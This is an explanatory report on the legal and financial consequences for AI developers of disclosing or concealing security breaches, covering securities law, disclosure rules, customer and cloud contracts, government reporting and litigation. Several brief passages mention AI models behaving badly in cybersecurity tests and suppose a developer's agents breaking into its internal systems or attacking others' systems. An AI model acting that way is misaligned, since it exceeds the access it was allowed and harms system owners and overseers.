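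In December, Yahoo announced another breach, from August 2013, which it said had affected more than a billion accounts. The breach had in fact affected all three billion. Verizon still wanted to buy the business, and in February 2017 the companies cut the price by $350 million, or about 7%. The part of Yahoo that Verizon didn't buy, later renamed Altaba, also agreed to pay half of certain future costs from the breaches and all the costs of shareholder lawsuits and the SEC's investigation. In April 2018, Altaba paid a $35 million penalty to settle the SEC's charge that Yahoo had misled investors. It was the SEC's first case against a company for failing to disclose a breach.

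The penalty was a tenth of the $350 million price cut, so Yahoo lost much more through the deal than to the regulator. Nobody can say how much of the cut was for the breaches and how much was for the late disclosure. If Yahoo had told Verizon before July 2016, Verizon might have offered less from the start, but it would have had no false statement to use in bargaining. Yahoo's contact with law enforcement had not made the theft public, and it may have helped US prosecutors, who in March 2017 charged two Russian intelligence officers and two hackers over the 2014 breach.

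### Anthropic's listing after its security incidents

Anthropic's record IPO in November 2026 seems to count against the idea that investors punish companies for breaches. On September 2, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company had described its response to recent security incidents. Less than three months later, its shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, even though the Nasdaq Composite index fell by 2.3% (*Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, EconoTimes, 2026).

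Estimates of Anthropic's value vary. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion at the close. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) had the company on track for $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50. The fall in price during the day explains only part of the gap. The two figures imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares, so the higher one may include stock options and other shares not yet issued. Celeny and colleagues' study found an average fall of 1.3% for data breaches, which would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $17 billion even at the lower value.

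The listing is nonetheless weak evidence that investors don't care. The incidents became public before the shares had a market price, so there is no earlier price for comparison. If they had lowered the offer price by 1.3%, from about $84 to $83, Anthropic would have raised roughly $1 billion less and no outsider could have noticed. The 17% rise shows only that first-day buyers would pay more than the offer price. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, Stan reports. Strong demand could have hidden a much larger discount.

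Anthropic had also warned investors that its own models could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. This was among the risks covered in about 94 of the roughly 300 pages of its prospectus, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Investors who had read the warning would have been less surprised by news of an incident than Verizon was in 2016.

The known incidents were also milder than a theft of weights. Some involved the behavior of Anthropic's models in cybersecurity tests, which makes them closer to loss-of-control incidents than to breaches. In another, an unintended route to several of its models stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without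 the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data, so investors had little reason to think Anthropic had lost its lead or would lose its customers.

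## Securities law before and after a stock listing

The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers purchases and sales of any security, including shares in private companies. It forbids misstating a material fact, or omitting one if the omission makes other statements misleading. In 2018, the SEC brought fraud charges against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million while exaggerating what its technology could do.

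Saying nothing is usually lawful. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. Justice Sotomayor's opinion contrasts a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. The second child tells a half-truth, and a company that does the same can be liable for fraud.

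Suppose an AI developer learns in May that an intruder has copied its model weights, then sells shares to private investors in June without mentioning the theft.

| What the company tells the buyers | Likely result under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about security | Usually no violation |
| "We take security seriously" | Probably too vague for a buyer to rely on |
| "We encrypt our weights and limit who can reach them" | Possibly a half-truth, even if accurate |
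| "Nobody has ever stolen our weights" | False statement |

Silence is riskier for people who trade on inside information. An executive who knows of the theft must either tell the buyer about it before selling her own shares or not sell them. Some courts have applied the same rule to companies that trade in their own stock, so a developer that stays silent while raising money, as in the first row of the table, is not entirely safe.

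A buyer who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove that the company meant to deceive or was reckless, that the buyer relied on the company's statements, and that the deception caused a loss. A contract claim is often easier to prove, because a company can be liable for a false warranty even if it made an honest mistake. The SEC does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement, and under a related statute it can win some cases by showing negligence.

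### What a public offering adds

To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement with the SEC. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks. A set of rules called Regulation S-K specifies most of the required contents (Dunshee, 2026). SEC staff review drafts, but the agency does not vouch for the result, as the cover of Anthropic's prospectus warns buyers.

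Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable to buyers of its registered shares if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required. Buyers need not prove that the company meant to deceive them, and usually need not prove that they relied on the statement. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have their own reasons to ask about breaches.

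Suppose a developer sells one billion shares at $80 and omits a required disclosure that its model weights were stolen. When the news comes out, the price falls to $70. Buyers who still hold their shares could claim up to $10 per share, or $10 billion in total, although the company could reduce that sum by proving that something else caused part of the fall. This liability adds to M, the penalty for concealment in the earlier inequality, and unlike a fixed fine, it grows with the fall in the share price.

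A company can submit the first draft of its registration statement confidentially, as OpenAI has done. Anthropic said when it submitted its draft that this gave it the option to go public after the SEC's review. A company must publish the registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, 2026, and set the price 23 days later. A company that discovered a material breach during those weeks would have to amend its prospectus or postpone the sale.

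Anthropic also discloses in its prospectus that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives them a clear legal basis for reporting a breach to the government even if the report might hurt the share price. Federal securities law still requires Anthropic to be as honest with investors as any other company.

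### Warning of a breach that has already happened

Companies usually describe breaches as something that could happen. Anthropic, for example, warned that its own models could introduce vulnerabilities. Such a warning helps the company if a breach comes later, because buyers of its shares knew of the danger. But if a company already knows of a serious breach and has told nobody, saying that one "could" happen may mislead buyers. Anthropic had publicly described several incidents before it filed, which lowers this risk for those incidents.

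In 2024, Alphabet settled a shareholder lawsuit over an undisclosed security flaw for $350 million, ten times the penalty that Yahoo's successor paid the SEC. Google had discovered in March 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private profile data for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and Google said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue in 2021.

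The Ninth Circuit went further in a case against Facebook, now Meta. Facebook had warned investors that third parties could misuse its users' data when, according to shareholders, it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 the court held that such a warning could be misleading even if the misuse had not yet harmed Facebook's business. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024, then dismissed it without a ruling. Other appeals courts have been more forgiving of risk warnings, but the Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

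The SEC used similar reasoning in October 2024, when it settled with four technology companies over what they had told investors about intrusions linked to the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Unisys paid $4 million, partly for describing the risk of intrusions as hypothetical when it knew of two in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. Mimecast, an email security firm, paid $990,000 for playing down a breach, partly by not explaining what source code the hackers had taken. An AI developer that disclosed only "access to some technical files" after hackers stole its model weights would invite the same complaint. Two of the five commissioners dissented from the settlements.

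### When a listed company must file

Listed companies use a public filing called Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form, in force since December 2023, requires this filing within four business days after a company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material. The four days run from that decision, which may come well after the discovery. If a company finds an intruder on Monday, March 1, 2027 and decides on Thursday, March 11 that the breach is material, the filing is due on Wednesday, March 17.

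The company must decide whether a breach is material "without unreasonable delay". In the release that adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) gave examples of stalling, such as postponing the directors' committee meeting on the question or rewriting the response plan during an incident to allow more time. An unfinished investigation does not always excuse a delay. If an intruder has reached what the company considers its "crown jewels", the company may know enough to call the breach material before it knows how much was taken.

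The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or reasonably likely material effects. It can leave out technical details that would hamper the repairs. If required information is not yet available, the company must add it later in an amendment, as Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) explains. River Financial Corp filed under Item 1.05 on June 25, 2026 and amended the filing three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of filing data.

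Missing the deadline has limited consequences. Filing late under Item 1.05 does not disqualify a company from using Form S-3, a short registration form that makes it quicker to raise more money. Failing to file on time is also not, by itself, fraud under Rule 10b-5. Neither protection covers a company that files something false.

Executives and employees who know of a material breach must not trade the company's shares until the breach is public. In 2017, Jun Ying, an executive at the credit bureau Equifax, worked out that the company had been breached and sold his shares before the announcement. He received a four-month prison sentence. A listed developer therefore has a reason to tell few employees about a breach. OpenAI was a private company in 2023, so it could announce one at an all-hands meeting without worrying that employees would use the news to trade its shares on the stock market.

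### When the Attorney General can allow a delay

A company may postpone the filing if the Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days and a second up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a national security risk can justify up to another 60, for a maximum of 120 days. Any further delay requires the SEC's approval.

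The Department of Justice (2023) considers the danger of disclosing a breach rather than the danger of the breach itself. Its guidelines suggest that disclosure will rarely be dangerous, because most companies can describe an incident in general terms without helping an attacker. A theft of model weights might therefore not qualify for a delay, since disclosure would give the thief nothing more. The case for delay would be stronger if the intruder had used a software flaw that nobody could yet fix, if the government had learned of the theft from a secret source, or if the government was about to seize the thief's servers.

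F5, whose products manage and protect network traffic, learned on August 9, 2025, that hackers working for a foreign state had been in its systems. It later found that they had taken source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay in disclosure on September 12, and F5 disclosed the breach on October 15. SEC staff appear willing to accept such decisions. Cooley's *Cybersecurity Form 8-Ks* describes a staff letter about a filing that the department had let another company postpone twice. The staff did not question the delay and asked only whether the incident was material.

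### Whether stolen weights would be material

The SEC refused to set a dollar threshold for materiality. In its release, it says that harm to a company's reputation, customer relationships or competitiveness can be material, and that a company may need to discuss loss of intellectual property. The release does not mention model weights, but a developer whose value rests on a few models would find it hard to deny that the weights are among its most valuable assets. F5's shares fell by more than 10% the day after it announced its breach, even though it said the breach had not materially affected its operations.

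A company is often unsure whether an intruder copied anything. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. In the earlier valuation example, a theft that let rivals match a company's models lowered its value by 9.1%. A 10% chance of such a theft would lower it by about 0.9%, or roughly $12 billion for a company worth $1.3 trillion. A reasonable investor might well want to know about an expected loss of that size, although 0.9% is well within the share price's normal daily movement.

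Some cases are weaker. Weights for a model the company is about to retire may be worth little, especially if free models perform as well. Alphabet or SpaceX could point to the size of its other businesses, and Anthropic could cite PitchBook's argument about the cost of switching.

Materiality also measures importance to investors, which can differ from danger to the public. If an intruder learned how to disable a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, the company might lose few sales. The government would want to know at once, but Item 1.05 might never require a filing.

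The rule may cover only some loss-of-control incidents. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence that jeopardizes the company's own information systems or the information in them. The definition does not require an outside attacker, and the SEC has said that an accident can qualify. A listed developer might therefore have to file if its agents broke into its internal systems. If its agents attacked somebody else's systems, as in the Hugging Face case, the incident would fall outside the definition unless it also endangered the developer's own systems. The developer might still have to disclose any resulting lawsuits or lost business to investors in other parts of its reports.

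### Whether telling the FBI starts the clock

A company can call the FBI or CISA without starting the four-day clock. The SEC's release says that a company may alert the government immediately after discovering an incident, before deciding whether the incident is material, and that sharing information does not necessarily mean the company has made that decision. SEC staff later said the same about consulting the Justice Department on a possible disclosure delay, according to Perkins Coie's *Corp Fin (and the DOJ and FBI) Issue Cybersecurity “Limited Disclosure Exception”*.

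What the company tells the agency may still become evidence. If the company tells the FBI on March 2 that an intruder has copied its newest model, but decides only on March 30 that the breach is material, the SEC can ask what the company learned in those four weeks. The company faces little risk if it can explain the delay, for example by showing that its early logs were wrong.

Item 1.05 also gives companies a reason to report early, because a listed developer that wants to delay public disclosure of a theft has to tell the government about it first. Requests for delay normally go through the FBI, and the disclosure deadline keeps running while the Justice Department considers them. The department advises companies to make contact well before they finish assessing materiality. Perkins Coie lists ten questions that the FBI asks, including exactly when the company decided to disclose, what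 the intruders affected and who they might be. The FBI says it will deny a request if the company did not immediately supply the time of its decision.

### Whether the rule still stands

Item 1.05 appears to remain in force in early December 2026, but financial trade groups oppose it. SEC Chair Paul Atkins announced a review of Regulation S-K in January. On April 10, five banking and financial trade associations responded by asking the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 and Item 106, which requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. They proposed narrower rules with safe harbours instead, according to freewritings.law. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same changes for foreign companies listed in the United States, which report material incidents on a different form.

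The associations had already petitioned against the incident rule, in a filing the SEC lists as *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. Critics worry that mandatory disclosure gives criminals another way to pressure victims. In November 2023, a month before Item 1.05 took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to disclose the gang's own attack. The SEC's overhaul had reached executive pay by November 13, 2026, when the agency proposed the changes that WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes.

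Many companies already announce breaches under Item 8.01, a general heading for other events with no compulsory deadline. *Cybersecurity Incidents* gives the example of Upbound Group, which used it in 2026 for incidents it called "not material" and promised to reconsider if the facts changed. If Item 1.05 were repealed, companies could also choose when to announce material breaches. The antifraud rules and the ban on insider trading would still apply. If Item 106 survives, Anthropic will have to describe its cybersecurity management in its first annual report, due in early 2027.

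### SolarWinds and later cases

The SEC's most ambitious case over a breach concerned SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software manages computer networks. In December 2020, SolarWinds disclosed that attackers had planted a vulnerability in Orion, exposing up to 18,000 customers. The US government blamed Russian intelligence. The share price fell more than 16% on the day of the announcement and another 8% the next day. The company later paid $26 million to settle a shareholder suit.

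On October 30, 2023, the SEC charged SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, with misleading investors about security weaknesses they knew of. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024) explains that this was the first time the SEC had charged a security chief personally over cybersecurity. The agency also argued that weak security violated a law on internal accounting controls, because the company's network and code were assets that outsiders had reached without permission. That theory would have let the SEC punish almost any listed company that suffered a breach.

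Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on July 18, 2024. He held that the accounting law covers financial controls, not passwords. He found the risk warnings in SolarWinds' filings stark enough, and noted that courts have faulted such warnings only when they described a risk as hypothetical after it had already come true. SolarWinds had received two earlier reports of trouble from customers but had not understood that they were part of one large attack, and the judge refused to fault it in hindsight. He also rejected the claim that its first Form 8-K was misleading, because the company had announced very bad news within two days of learning of the attack.

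The one group of claims that survived concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which said that the company limited employees' access to its network and enforced strong passwords. According to the SEC, the company gave out administrator access almost indiscriminately, and one server's password was "solarwinds123". The judge rejected the defense that the statement was meant for customers, because false statements on a public website can be securities fraud. He found the company's more general boasts in blog posts, podcasts and press releases too vague for investors to rely on.

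This part of the ruling could matter a good deal to AI developers, which publish detailed policies on how they protect their weights. If a developer says it restricts access to a small group when most of its engineers can copy the files, it has made the kind of specific claim that survived. Rule 10b-5 could also apply to such a claim by a private developer if investors relied on it when buying shares. Breaches tend to expose gaps between published policy and practice, so a company with such a gap has another reason to keep a breach quiet.

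The court never decided whether SolarWinds' statement was fraudulent. On July 2, 2025, the parties told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On November 20, they instead filed to dismiss the whole case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's discretion and says the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), SolarWinds and Brown gave up any claim to recover their legal costs.

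In February 2025 the SEC created a unit for cyber and emerging technologies, whose stated priorities include fraudulent cybersecurity disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (January 2026) found that lawyers still expected scrutiny from the agency. Shareholders can also sue regardless of what the SEC decides. In December 2025 they sued F5, alleging that it had misled them about its security. The Justice Department had approved F5's delay in disclosing a breach on Form 8-K, but that approval did not protect what the company had said about its security.

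## Customer confidence and contract terms with partners

Customers give AI developers some of their most sensitive information. A law firm may upload its clients' documents, and a software company may upload its source code. Customers who use AI agents often hand over passwords or access tokens so that the agents can work in their email and databases. An intruder in the developer's systems could copy the data or use those credentials to enter the customers' own systems. Many frontier developers are also customers of cloud companies, and store their model weights and research on computers they rent from them.

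A customer who learns of a breach can stop using the service the same day, demand an audit, claim damages or switch to a competitor. The contract limits what the customer can audit and claim, and sometimes makes switching expensive.

### How many customers leave after a breach

Academic studies of what customers did after a breach mostly find brief losses. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) examined transactions in India before and after a food-delivery platform exposed users' names, email addresses and passwords, but no payment details. It compared digital payments with cash, since people who pay cash have less to fear from a leak. Digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash, but the gap had closed three months later. The numbers of customers joining and leaving changed only slightly and briefly, and breaches at a bank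 and an online grocer had even weaker effects. The 9% may overstate the lost business, because some customers could have switched to cash and kept ordering.

Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* examines a hospitality company that exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika's *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (2018) compares a retailer's customers whose data was exposed in a breach with its other customers. The exposed customers spent less and moved some of their purchases to the retailer's unaffected sales channels. This comparison would miss a general loss of trust, because the other customers may also have spent less after hearing the news.

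Commercial surveys suggest much larger losses. In a survey by the research firm Javelin, 33% of breach victims said they would shop elsewhere if their preferred retailer was breached, and 30% said they would change healthcare provider, according to SecurityWeek's *Data Breaches Can Lead to Customer Drop-Off, Survey Finds*. Chain Store Age reports a survey by the security firm Cyberint in which 82% said they would probably abandon a finance app that leaked their personal information. However, leaving takes more effort than saying you would leave, and Cyberint has a commercial interest in making breaches look expensive. If a third of customers left for good, revenue would stay down for years, but Molitor found a recovery within months.

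The difference greatly affects L, the loss from publicity. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, and a breach initially cuts its sales by 9%, but they recover fully at a steady rate over three months. The company loses about $225 million. If the breach instead permanently cuts revenue by 2%, the company loses $400 million every year.

AI chatbots could be an exception to the pattern of quick recovery. The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches* argues that angry customers complain and come back, while frightened ones stay away. Chatbot users may have more to fear than bank customers, whose leaked card numbers can be replaced, because nobody can take back a leaked conversation about an illness or a marriage.

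These studies also concern consumers, while Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. A company's security chief can cut off a supplier for thousands of employees at once, and a business that already uses models from several developers can quickly move its work from one to another. PitchBook argues that switching would be harder for a business that relies on Claude Code. Researchers do not seem to have measured how business customers respond to a breach at a frontier developer.

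### Which breaches a customer must hear about

A business that sends personal data to an AI service usually accepts a data processing addendum, a contract on how the supplier will handle that data. Anthropic promises in its *Data Processing Addendum* to give written notice within 48 hours of becoming aware of a "Security Breach". OpenAI (2025) promises notice "without undue delay", with no limit in hours.

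Both companies promise this notice only for breaches of personal data that they handle for the customer. The table applies their definitions, and those of two cloud companies, to different thefts.

| What the intruder copies | Whose systems are breached | Notice to the customer under published breach clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in a customer's prompts | Anthropic or OpenAI | Required |
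| A customer's source code, with no personal data | Anthropic or OpenAI | Not required |
| The developer's research or weights | Anthropic or OpenAI | Not required |
| Weights that a developer stores in the cloud | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Not required |
| Weights that a developer stores in the cloud | Microsoft | Probably required |

The cloud rows show what a developer can expect as a customer. The European Sovereign Cloud terms of AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, define a security incident as a breach affecting personal data, which would not normally include model weights. Microsoft's clause, quoted in The Language Firm's *The Vendor Language Brief*, covers customer data as well as personal data, so it would probably include weights a developer had uploaded.

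OpenAI requires its suppliers to report more security incidents than it promises to report to its customers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* requires suppliers to report actual or suspected incidents within 48 hours. OpenAI has an internal response plan for any event that compromises its services, but its November 2024 security measures commit it to telling customers only about breaches of personal data, not about suspected incidents.

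The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI would not have required notice under these terms, because the hacker took no information about customers. Large customers can negotiate broader clauses, and a bank that depends on one developer's model has good reason to ask for notice if that model's weights are stolen.

When the developer does have to notify customers, thousands of them may hear of the breach within days. Some may then be legally required to tell regulators or the people affected, so the news will probably get out whether or not the developer calls the FBI. In the first invented example, suppose publicity is certain either way, so p and q both equal 1. Reporting then costs $490 million, while staying silent costs $800 million. A theft of weights doesn't trigger these notices, so the developer could realistically stay silent.

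Anthropic and AWS both state that notifying a customer is not an admission of fault. This removes one legal reason to delay the notice, but it does not stop the customer from using the facts in a claim.

### What customers can demand

An audit lets the customer check the developer's security for itself. Anthropic normally allows one every 12 months, and the customer pays its own costs and Anthropic's. After a breach of personal data, Anthropic pays its own costs, and it allows an extra audit if there are signs that it has not complied with the addendum. OpenAI allows one audit a year at the customer's expense, with no exception for a breach, and only as far as data protection law requires. AWS normally provides reports by outside auditors instead. Customers of its European Sovereign Cloud can ask for a different audit and can end the contract if AWS refuses.

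Anthropic and OpenAI both limit the damages a customer can recover. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar claims for lost profits and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement set the same cap but allowed claims for lost profits if OpenAI had failed to follow its own security measures. It also lifted the cap for gross negligence or willful misconduct. A newer OpenAI agreement took effect in January 2026, and an automated summary of it, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, lists a similar cap.

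Suppose a customer paid an AI company $2 million in the past year and loses $30 million in profits because a breach exposed its product plans. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer could recover none of the lost profits. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, it could recover up to $2 million if OpenAI neglected its security measures, or more if OpenAI grossly neglected them.

These limits make one customer's claim affordable, but a company that conceals a breach may lose their protection. California law governs both companies' standard contracts with most US customers, and it does not let a company escape liability for its own fraud or willful injury. If the developer had hidden the breach while assuring the customer that its plans were safe, the customer might be able to claim the full $30 million. The customer would have a harder case if the developer had never told it anything false. Concealment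 therefore adds to M, the extra penalty for staying silent.

The standard contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and losses. Both developers' indemnities cover intellectual-property claims, such as a lawsuit alleging that a model's output copies someone's work. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include this protection for customers who build products on its models. These indemnities would not help a hospital whose patients sued it because an intruder had read their records on the developer's systems.

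Anthropic's customers can end the standard contract at any time. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer could leave early if OpenAI materially broke the contract and did not fix the problem within 30 days. An intrusion is not necessarily a breach of contract, since a determined hacker can get past reasonable defenses. A customer that had committed to a minimum payment and left early without a material breach would immediately owe the rest of that minimum. It might instead stop using the service but keep paying, so OpenAI would lose the revenue only when the contract was due for renewal.

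A developer's cloud supplier may have more power over it than any customer. AWS can suspend an account immediately on notice if it reasonably finds that the account's use poses a security risk (AWS, 2026). A developer that tells AWS about an intruder in its account therefore risks losing the computers it uses to serve its own customers. AWS also accepts no liability for the value of a customer's content, so a developer on these terms could not recover the value of stolen weights from AWS. The largest developers negotiate their own cloud contracts, most of which are secret. AWS would also have strong commercial reasons not to cut off such large customers.

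### When a report reveals a partner's secrets

A developer that wants to report a breach may have promised to keep some of the facts confidential. Suppose a developer stores its weights with AWS on the standard terms. An intruder gets in through a flaw in a storage feature that AWS has not announced, then copies the weights and some of a business customer's prompts. AWS engineers explain privately how the feature failed. The developer drafts a report to the FBI, though no law requires it to report.

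| Information in the draft | Who may object | Can the developer share it voluntarily? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own access logs and a list of the stolen weights | Nobody | Yes |
| Its engineers' own analysis of the flaw | Possibly AWS | Yes, if they did not use AWS's confidential information |
| AWS's private explanation | AWS | No exception in the AWS terms |
| The customer's prompts | The customer | No exception in Anthropic's standard terms or OpenAI's 2025 terms |

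AWS forbids its customers to disclose its confidential information during the contract and for five years afterwards. The clause has no exception for disclosures required by law, although a private contract cannot override a valid subpoena. It also forbids public communications about the customer's use of AWS services, so a public notice explaining how an intruder got in could violate that term as well.

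Anthropic may disclose a customer's confidential information to the extent that a law or a court or agency order requires it. It must then notify the customer promptly, unless the law forbids that, and help the customer to narrow the disclosure. OpenAI's 2025 agreement included a similar exception. Neither exception covers a voluntary call to the FBI. OpenAI's agreement also let it share information about content that broke its rules if it had suspended or terminated the customer responsible and sharing was reasonably necessary to protect others. That exception could apply if the intruder had used their own account for the attack, but it would not cover an innocent customer's prompts.

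The developer could leave AWS's explanation and the prompts out of its report. The FBI would still learn of the theft, but it might not learn how the intruder got in, which is what other companies using the same storage feature most need to know. The developer could instead ask AWS and the customer for permission, but it would have to tell them about the breach first. It could also give the FBI a limited report and let prosecutors subpoena the rest, since the disclosure would then be compulsory. A subpoena takes time, and the developer would usually have to notify the customer before or soon after handing over the prompts.

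The law may permit some reports that a contract forbids. In *Fomby-Denson v. Department of the Army* (2001), a federal appeals court held that public policy prevented a former employee from using a settlement agreement to penalize the Army for reporting her alleged crimes. A developer could argue that a confidentiality clause likewise cannot stop it from reporting a hacker. AWS could reply that the developer was free to report the crime without revealing how an unannounced product works. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed to encourage companies to share information about threats, does not settle the matter because it does not override private contracts.

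A lawsuit seems unlikely, since a cloud company would gain little from suing a customer for helping the FBI, but the damages could be large. In OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the ban on claims for lost profits did not apply to breaches of confidentiality, and a court might treat a deliberate disclosure as willful misconduct, which would also remove the cap on damages. A lawyer with a few hours to review a draft breach report would probably advise cutting anything that came from a partner. Developers could avoid the problem by adding an exception for good-faith reports to law enforcement when they next negotiate their contracts.

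### When the customer is the government

A developer that sells to the government may have to report breaches. The Defense Department's standard cybersecurity clause requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, even if they do not yet know what the intruder took. Contractors must also keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and let the department examine them if it asks.

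The clause covers incidents that affect sensitive but unclassified defense information, the contractor's systems that hold it, or certain support critical to military operations. A developer might keep defense information on one network and train its models on another. If an intruder copied weights only from the training network, the 72-hour rule might not apply, and the government might not hear of the theft even though it is a customer.

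Some developers work for the department under "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal purchasing rules. In June 2025, OpenAI received one worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools. A separate regulation requires the department to include the same reporting duty in these agreements if the contractor's systems hold covered defense information.

Civilian agencies generally use cloud services that have been through FedRAMP, the federal program for checking cloud security. Under FedRAMP's incident procedures, providers have had one hour after identifying an incident to alert affected agencies, and in many cases CISA too. If a developer sells its model through another company's authorized cloud, that company may make the report. These duties apply to the service that agencies use, so they may not cover a theft from the developer's separate research systems.

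Reporting a breach can expose a contractor to liability under the False Claims Act if the report leads the government to discover that promised security was missing. The Act applies when a company knowingly bills the government while misrepresenting that it has met an important requirement. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not honest mistakes. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim.

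Suppose a developer promises to encrypt an agency's data but sends 12 monthly invoices without doing so. It then reports an intrusion, and the agency's investigators find the files unencrypted. If the missing encryption made the service worth $10 million less, the developer could owe $30 million, plus up to about $350,000 in penalties. Under Defense Department rules, a report is not by itself evidence of inadequate security, but investigators may find such evidence when the report leads them to examine the affected systems.

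Reporting can also help the contractor's defense. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a broken requirement can create liability only if it was material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency learns that the encryption is missing and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A contractor that stays silent cannot use this argument, and failing to make a required report can itself lead to a claim. The Justice Department listed failure to report breaches among the violations it would pursue when it announced its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in 2021.

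Employees have a financial reason to expose missing security. The False Claims Act lets them sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of what it recovers. In 2015, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne fired its head of cybersecurity, Brian Markus, after he refused to sign documents stating that it complied with security requirements in its federal contracts. Markus sued under the act, alleging that the company had misrepresented its compliance. Aerojet settled for $9 million on the second day of the trial in 2022, without a finding of liability, and Markus received $2.61 million.

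## Lawsuits, discovery and lawyers' control of breach investigations

Brian Markus could sue Aerojet because he had run its cybersecurity and knew what it lacked. Most people who sue over a breach know only what the company or the press has told them. They get the rest through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Documents that a company's staff write in the first days of a breach can therefore become the main evidence against it two years later.

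Who sues depends largely on what the intruder took. If it was personal data, users can bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. In California, consumers can each claim roughly $100 to $800, without proving a financial loss, if poor security allowed the theft of certain data, such as an email address with its password. A developer that lost such data on a million Californians could face claims of $100 million to $800 million.

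A theft of model weights does not directly harm users, so shareholders are more likely to sue than users are. Federal law usually halts discovery in a shareholder class action until the judge has decided whether the complaint is strong enough to proceed. Shareholders must therefore base the complaint on company filings, news stories and interviews with former employees. This helps a company that has kept a breach quiet, because shareholders can't use discovery to find out whether one happened.

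### Which records an opponent can obtain

In the invented example below, an AI developer detects an intruder on March 1, and customers whose data the intruder copied sue in September.

| Date | Record | Can the customers usually obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Access logs and the automatic alert | Yes |
| March 1 | Engineers' chat messages about the alert | Yes |
| March 2 | The general counsel's email asking an outside law firm about the company's legal duties | No |
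| March 3 | An email telling the FBI about the intruder | Usually, unless a statute protects it |
| March 4 | The contract with a forensic firm, which investigates intrusions | Usually |
| March 25 | The forensic firm's report | Depends on why the firm wrote it and who used it |
| March 30 | Minutes of a board meeting about the breach | Yes, except for legal advice |
| April 5 | A lawyer's memo on how to defend a lawsuit | No |

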